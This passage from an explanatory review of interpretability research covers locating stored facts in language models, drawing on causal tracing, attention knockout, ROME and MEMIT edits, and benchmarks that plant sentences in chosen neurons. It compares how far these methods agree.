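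The same thing happened at the subject's tokens. Restoring nine attention layers at a time after noise gave small positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30. After the constant, the large effects were in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30.

A sharper map may still be wrong, and nobody has an independent record of where GPT-2 XL processes these facts. But the small effects spread over many layers after noise are what we would expect if restoring almost any clean activity slightly repairs a scrambled run. The fitted constant removes most of these effects, which is a good reason to prefer it. Even so, a strong effect at the last token of the prompt most likely shows where the answer arrives from the subject, and the fact itself may be stored much earlier.

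### Three steps and several locations

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information travels through a model during recall. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Their main tool was attention knockout, which stops one token position from attending to another by setting that attention to zero in a range of layers. It leaves the MLP blocks in place, so it removes much less than skipping a layer.

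They describe recall as three steps:

1. **Enriching the subject.** MLP blocks add many associations to the state at the subject's last token. The researchers converted that state into vocabulary scores and checked the top 50 tokens against Wikipedia text about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens were related to it. For Iron Man they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
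2. **Passing on the relation.** The last token of the prompt picks up what the question asks for. Blocking its attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%.
3. **Extracting the answer.** In higher layers, the last token reads the enriched subject. Blocking its attention to the subject there lowered the probability by up to 60%.

Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP blocks at the subject's last token to find out what enriches its representation. Zeroing early MLP outputs cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten blocks may well cause general damage, and vocabulary scores are only a rough guide to what an intermediate state contains. The comparison with attention makes the result more convincing, though the two kinds of block may not be equally easy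 to disrupt.

In the third step, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the right answer as its top word in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. When an attention layer did this, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads had picked it out from many other associations rather than just copying it. In 30.2% of these cases, a head's weights also directly linked a token of the subject to the answer. Such links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

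The question of where a model stores the Eiffel Tower's location could have several correct answers. Early and middle MLP blocks may add "Paris" to the state at "Tower", along with "iron", "Gustave" and much else. Heads in higher layers may select "Paris" from that state when the prompt is about location. If one of those heads also links "Eiffel" to "Paris" in its own weights, the association exists in two places. Damaging or restoring any of these components could have a large effect.

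Geva and colleagues emphasise early MLP blocks, while the original causal traces peaked in the middle layers. These results may not conflict, because zeroing and restoring can favour different layers for the same fact in the same model. Suppose an early block prepares the subject's name and a middle block uses it to look up the city. Zeroing the early block ruins the lookup, which points to the early layers. In a noisy run, restoring only the early block's output may not be enough, but restoring the middle block's output brings the answer back.

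### Where the pattern fails to carry over

Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, although early attention at the subject's last token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, it used 100 facts that the model recalled correctly.

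In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token generally had the largest effect. GPT-2 Large was a partial exception, because early attention also contributed strongly. In the Qwen 2.5 models, early attention had a large effect. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. They mostly kept their original model's pattern, which suggests that the difference between model families arises in the original training or design and that later training doesn't easily change it.

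Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLP blocks for recall. One of their own tests is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. They restored a state, as in causal tracing, but held either the attention or the MLP output at its noisy value in the layers where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows, to the nearest percent, how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

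| Model | MLP held at noisy value | Attention held at noisy value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 1.5B | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLP blocks about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They zeroed the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention outputs in Qwen substantially reduced that count.

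That drop shows that Qwen needs early attention to process the subject, but not that attention stores the facts, because the model may need those layers to join the parts of a name. In Pythia 2.8B, ablating attention in the first two layers also did severe damage, but the athlete's sport only became available in the MLP blocks that followed. Choe and colleagues consider differences in how the models split names into tokens as one possible cause, which would fit this reading. A map of GPT-2 XL may not apply to another model family.

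### Do restoring and zeroing agree?

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answer and its confidence depend on the same components, using both methods on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. To measure confidence, they trained a probe to predict from the last layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly.

The causal tracing experiment replaced the subject's token vectors with zeros and restored one state at a time. A second experiment zeroed single attention and MLP blocks in otherwise intact models. A third zeroed random sets containing about a fifth of the blocks and used regression to estimate each block's contribution.

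In all three experiments, interventions that affected the answer tended to affect the probe's confidence as well. For single-block zeroing, the relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. Causal tracing also reproduced the original study's two clusters, one in earlier layers at the subject and one in later layers at the end of the prompt.

But the two methods agree about whether answers and confidence share components, which doesn't show whether they would place a fact in the same layer. Teplica and colleagues did not compare the two maps layer by layer, and they used a question set for tracing that they did not use for zeroing. They also warn that zeroing an early or late MLP block sometimes did severe general damage.

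Tracing had the opposite weakness in one example, "What is the owner of Google Street View?" Restoring the token vector of any one word in the product's name did little, because the model needed the words together. Restoring "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run.

The comparison by Choe and colleagues is more informative about location because it applied both methods to the same models at the same token. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring and zeroing both pointed to early MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoring showed no clear role for attention at the last subject token, but zeroing early attention caused a clear drop. The two tests used different measures, the probability of one answer and the share of related tokens, so this disagreement could come from the measures as well as the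 interventions. A cleaner test would restore and zero the same blocks on the same prompts and record the log-probability of the same answer.

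## Experiments that test a location by editing or by planting facts

If a layer stores the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, changing that layer's weights should change the model's answer about where the tower is. Researchers often make such edits to confirm a location they found by other means, but an edit can also work in a layer that never held the fact. Researchers can instead plant a fact in known weights and test whether a localisation method finds it.

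### How a rank-one edit works

Meng and colleagues moved the Space Needle to Paris with a method called rank-one model editing, or ROME. It changes a single matrix W, the one that produces an MLP block's output. At each token, the block computes a vector of neuron activations k (the key) and outputs v = Wk (the value). To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME takes three steps:

1. Record the key k at "Tower", the subject's last token.
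2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when v* replaces the block's output at that token.
3. Change W so that the key k produces v*.

The simplest way to do step 3 is to add this matrix to W:

Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Then (W + Δ)k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, as required. The method is called rank-one because Δ is a single column multiplied by a single row. For another subject with key k′, the output shifts by (v* − Wk) × (kᵀk′ / kᵀk). A subject whose key has no overlap with the tower's is unaffected, and one that overlaps by a tenth gets a tenth of the shift. ROME reduces these side effects by using statistics on the keys in ordinary text to steer the change away from directions that many keys share. Its successor MEMIT, which Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, uses a similar formula to write many facts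 at once and spreads the change over several layers.

None of these steps requires W to hold the original fact. In the toy model, layer B adds 4 to the "Paris" logit. Suppose the model also has a layer D that adds nothing on any prompt, and someone edits it to add 9 to the "Rome" logit on prompts about the Eiffel Tower. "Rome" then has a probability of 0.99 and "Paris" less than 0.01. The edit succeeds even though D held no information about the tower and B still adds 4 to "Paris".

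### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better in the layers that causal tracing picks out. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false answer to write in. They edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

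rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

For each fact and layer, they also added noise to the subject, restored five neighbouring MLP outputs, and recorded what share of the lost probability came back.

ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J because the average tracing effect is large in the early layers. For many individual facts, though, the effect peaks in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If edits worked best where the tracing effect peaks, editing layer 6 should work less well for those facts. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

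They then measured how much of the variance in rewrite score each factor explains. The table includes two of the other editing tasks they tried. Fact erasure edits the model to lower the probability of the true answer. Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and edits the model to give the true answer despite the noise.

| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
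|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Write a false fact | Fine-tuning one layer | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |
| Fact erasure | ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Fact forcing | ROME | 42.2% | 0.4% | 42.5% |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning one layer | 69.7% | 10.4% | 72.4% |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

Once the choice of layer is known, causal tracing adds almost nothing. It adds the most, about 3 percentage points, for fact forcing with fine-tuning. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is the task most like causal tracing.

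Most of the 94.7% in the first row probably reflects the failure of edits in the last layer, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. With scores that close to the maximum, tracing had very little variation left to predict. But this can't explain the whole result. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in scores on reworded prompts, and tracing still added just 2.4 points.

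Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with zero ablation. They zeroed the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the subject's tokens and measured the share of the answer's probability that disappeared. That share didn't predict where ROME would work either.

### A wrong map, or two different properties?

One explanation is that tracing and zeroing identify the wrong layers. The other is that the layers where a model stores a fact need not be the layers where someone can overwrite it.

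The results fit the second explanation better, because ROME works at almost every tested layer of GPT-J. If a successful edit showed that a layer stored the fact, nearly all of those layers would store nearly every fact, and no localisation method could pick out one of them. Edit success is therefore a poor standard for judging the maps, and their failure to predict it doesn't show whether they are right or wrong.

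Hase and colleagues also favour the second explanation. They suggest that editing one layer can override information that the model accumulates over five or ten others, and sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

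A third possibility is that each fact is spread so widely that any edit reaches part of it. When the analysis was repeated on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects to check this, tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points. However, those facts were selected using tracing, so if tracing is misleading, the selection is too.

### Average maps and individual facts

Park and Jo found closer agreement between localisation and editing, at least in one model. They studied LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), which are masked diffusion models. Such models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo compared causal tracing with two other ways to locate facts. Gradient attribution estimates how sensitive the answer is to each MLP output. For MLP knockout, they zeroed ten neighbouring MLP outputs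 at the subject's last token and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability.

They then edited four neighbouring layers at a time with MEMIT, moving this window through the model. The figures are rank correlations across layers.

| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and MLP knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and edit success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

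The three localisation methods agree closely in both models. In Dream, all three point to the early and middle layers, but edits to later layers also work well. So even when zeroing and restoring agree, their results may not show where an edit will succeed.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring windows overlap, which smooths the curves, as it did in the original causal traces. Two smooth curves that both decline towards the end of a model will correlate strongly. The knockout test also measured damage only to the correct answer, so some of the effect in early layers could be general damage to the model.

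The correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA doesn't contradict the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared layers, using different facts for locating and for editing. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer. A map averaged over facts could show which part of a model usually processes subjects without showing where the model stores any particular fact.

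Both studies find that tracing helps in choosing which token to edit. In the diffusion models, edits worked best at the subject's last token, where tracing has its early peak, and much less well at tokens after the subject. Hase and colleagues note that ROME also works better at that token on average.

### Edits at random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2025 study from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that a successful edit can be misleading. It concerns truthfulness rather than a single fact. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes made the model more truthful.

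As a control, the new study first repeated the edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and most of the random sets had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that the chosen heads are special than it looks, because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and which vector to add. If a head's activations don't separate true from false answers well, this method gives it a poor vector, even if a better one would work.

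The study therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. It used pairs of true and false answers to train a small change to the heads' contribution, and scored the results for truthfulness and informativeness. Edits at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer. In many cases, edits at the same random heads that had looked useless before also did about as well.

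Editing sixteen heads at once might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so the study also edited 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that sample is typical, around 200 heads in the model could each control truthfulness equally well. The originally chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be connected with truthfulness somehow, but they have no special role in controlling what the model writes.

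The ROME results suggest that the same problem affects single facts, though these might be easier to locate than truthfulness, which involves many facts and a style of answering. A successful edit proves that changing a component can control the answer, but not that the component produced the original answer or that changing another component wouldn't work just as well. To use an edit as evidence of a special location, researchers would at least have to compare it with the best edit of the same size elsewhere.

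### Does an edit change the fact?

An edit that changes the model's answer to one prompt may leave most of the fact unchanged. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada when the prompt began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

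In tests on larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME changed the answer to the edited prompt at least 96% of the time, but the edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms much less often.

"Knowledge neurons" did worse even on the basic test. Niu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which edits to these neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. When they zeroed the neurons they had found for singular and plural words in BERT, the probabilities shifted, but at most 5.2% of its choices between a correct and an incorrect form changed, so the rest of the model usually still determined the choice.

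They conclude that these methods change associations between particular words, which is part of why they object to the word "knowledge". ROME's failures support this conclusion and are also what its formula predicts, because the edit applies to the key at "Canada" and a prompt that starts with "Ottawa" produces a different key. But the model might store "Canada has the capital Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" in different places, so ROME may have overwritten one association and left the other unchanged. This is a reason for localisation studies to test several forms of a fact.

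A failed edit doesn't rule out a location either. Park and Jo found that their edits to LLaDA often failed when the new answer was several tokens long. They had optimised the edit with the whole answer blank, but LLaDA fills in an answer one piece at a time, so the answer is soon partly complete. When they included partly completed answers in the optimisation, success on four-token answers rose from 39% to 73%, with the same layers and number of optimisation steps. Someone who had tried only the original edit might have concluded that the layers were wrong.

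### Planting sentences in chosen neurons

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows where a pretrained model stores its facts. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They collected 156 sentences defining things, such as the Gamma variant of Covid-19, that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data had been gathered.

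For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model and picked a random 1% of its MLP neurons. They trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. They then used each localisation method to select 1% of the neurons in every layer. The table shows what percentage of the trained neurons each method found.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B |
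|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 |
| Zeroing neurons one at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Size of the neuron's contribution | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Integrated gradients is the method used to find "knowledge neurons". Hard Concrete and Slimming come from research on making networks smaller. Both learn how much each neuron matters while adjusting all the neurons together.

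Zeroing did better than chance in every model, so the damage from removing a neuron contains some information about where the sentence is. But in GPT-2 XL it found only about 4% of the planted neurons, while Hard Concrete found seven times as many. Zeroing also took a lot of compute, since it needs a separate run for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP neurons. Chang and colleagues give no zeroing result for their largest model, Pythia 6.9B.

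The likely reason is that when 3,000 planted neurons share a sentence, removing one hardly affects it, and that small effect is hard to distinguish from the effects of removing neurons that matter for predicting English in general. Zeroing should then work better when fewer neurons hold the sentence, and it does. Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in only 0.1% of the neurons and had each method pick out 0.1%. In GPT-2 small, where 0.1% is about 37 neurons, zeroing found 54.1% of the planted neurons, nearly as many as Hard Concrete's 56.4%. In GPT-2 XL, where 0.1% is about 307 neurons, zeroing found 14.3% and Hard Concrete 47.5%.

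This benchmark can't measure how well zeroing whole layers works, because the planted neurons are spread evenly over all the layers and there is no correct layer to find. It also counts as correct only the neurons that training changed. Reproducing the sentence may depend on many others, such as neurons that recognise its first words, and the benchmark penalises a method for selecting one of them even if that neuron is necessary. A sentence planted in a random 1% of neurons also may not resemble a fact learned in ordinary training.

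### Deleting text the model already knows

Chang and colleagues made a second benchmark from passages that models had memorised during ordinary training, including poems, software licences and digits of pi. They located neurons for one passage, zeroed them, and checked whether the model forgot that passage and still remembered the others. They argue that this is a stricter test of location than editing, because zeroing neurons gives a researcher much less freedom to change the model's behaviour than rewriting weights does.

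Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But every method also damaged other memorised passages, so none found neurons specific to one passage. Chang and colleagues left the bottom layer out of this test because zeroing neurons there harmed memorised text indiscriminately, much as removing cornerstone layers harms every task.

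The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, so methods that found more planted neurons also found neurons whose joint removal did more to erase the target. This supports removing a well-chosen group of neurons and checking other passages for damage, which is very different from removing one layer and checking only the target.

More recent work plants other kinds of answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes tests on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. It scores a method on these tests by the chance that the method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The circuits carry out procedures rather than recall facts, so a good score doesn't show that a method can find where a fact is stored. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) aims to isolate memorised text during training, and also applies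 Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to find memorised text afterwards. Isolating text during training could make a more realistic test than planting it in a finished model, because the model would learn the text along with everything else.

### Building an MLP block that holds known facts

Garcia and colleagues can write facts into an MLP block by formula, without any training. Their simplest construction starts with two random matrices, A and G, which turn a key k into a vector of neuron activations:

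φ(k) = (Ak) ⊙ (Gk)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. For facts that link keys kᵢ to values vᵢ, the output matrix is

B = Σ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

Given a key k, the block multiplies each vᵢ by φ(kᵢ) · φ(k) and outputs the sum. Apart from a constant factor, φ(kᵢ) · φ(k) is approximately (kᵢ · k)². If all keys have length 1, the matching fact gets a weight of 1, while a fact whose key has a dot product of 0.3 with k gets only 0.09. Squaring therefore reduces interference between facts. With enough neurons for the number of facts, the output is closer to the correct value than to any other.

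In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that building a block this way lets researchers know exactly how it holds its facts. This would be useful for testing localisation methods. Subtracting vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ from B removes one fact's entry and leaves the others intact. A researcher could compare the effect of this deletion with that of zeroing the whole block.

Garcia and colleagues have used such blocks to study storage capacity and editing, rather than to score localisation methods. In one experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed block that stored facts about books and their authors, then replaced it with a block in which up to 10% of the facts were different. They scored the edits out of 1, counting the edited facts, the unedited facts and reworded prompts. With 10% of the facts changed, blocks that had learned their facts by gradient descent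 scored 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method they tested. Blocks built by formula scored above 0.98. The location of the facts was known in advance, and replacing the block there changed the intended facts with little effect on the others.

A test of layer removal would need a deeper model, because a one-layer transformer has only one MLP block to find. A researcher could put different facts in MLP blocks at different layers, freeze those blocks, and train the rest of the model to use them. Zeroing each layer in turn would show whether the largest drop for each fact occurs at the layer where the researcher put it. Storing a second copy of some facts in another layer would show how often a sweep misses a layer that stores a fact because a backup exists, as it missed layers B and C in the toy model.

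The other layers might learn some of the facts during training, so the facts' locations would no longer be fully known. Deleting a fact's entries from every block that holds them would test for this, because the model should then do no better than chance on that fact unless other layers had learned it. Such a model would still store facts much more neatly than one that learned everything from ordinary text. If removing layers failed to find the facts even in this simpler case, the method would be hard to trust in a model like GPT-J, but success would not be enough to show that it works there.
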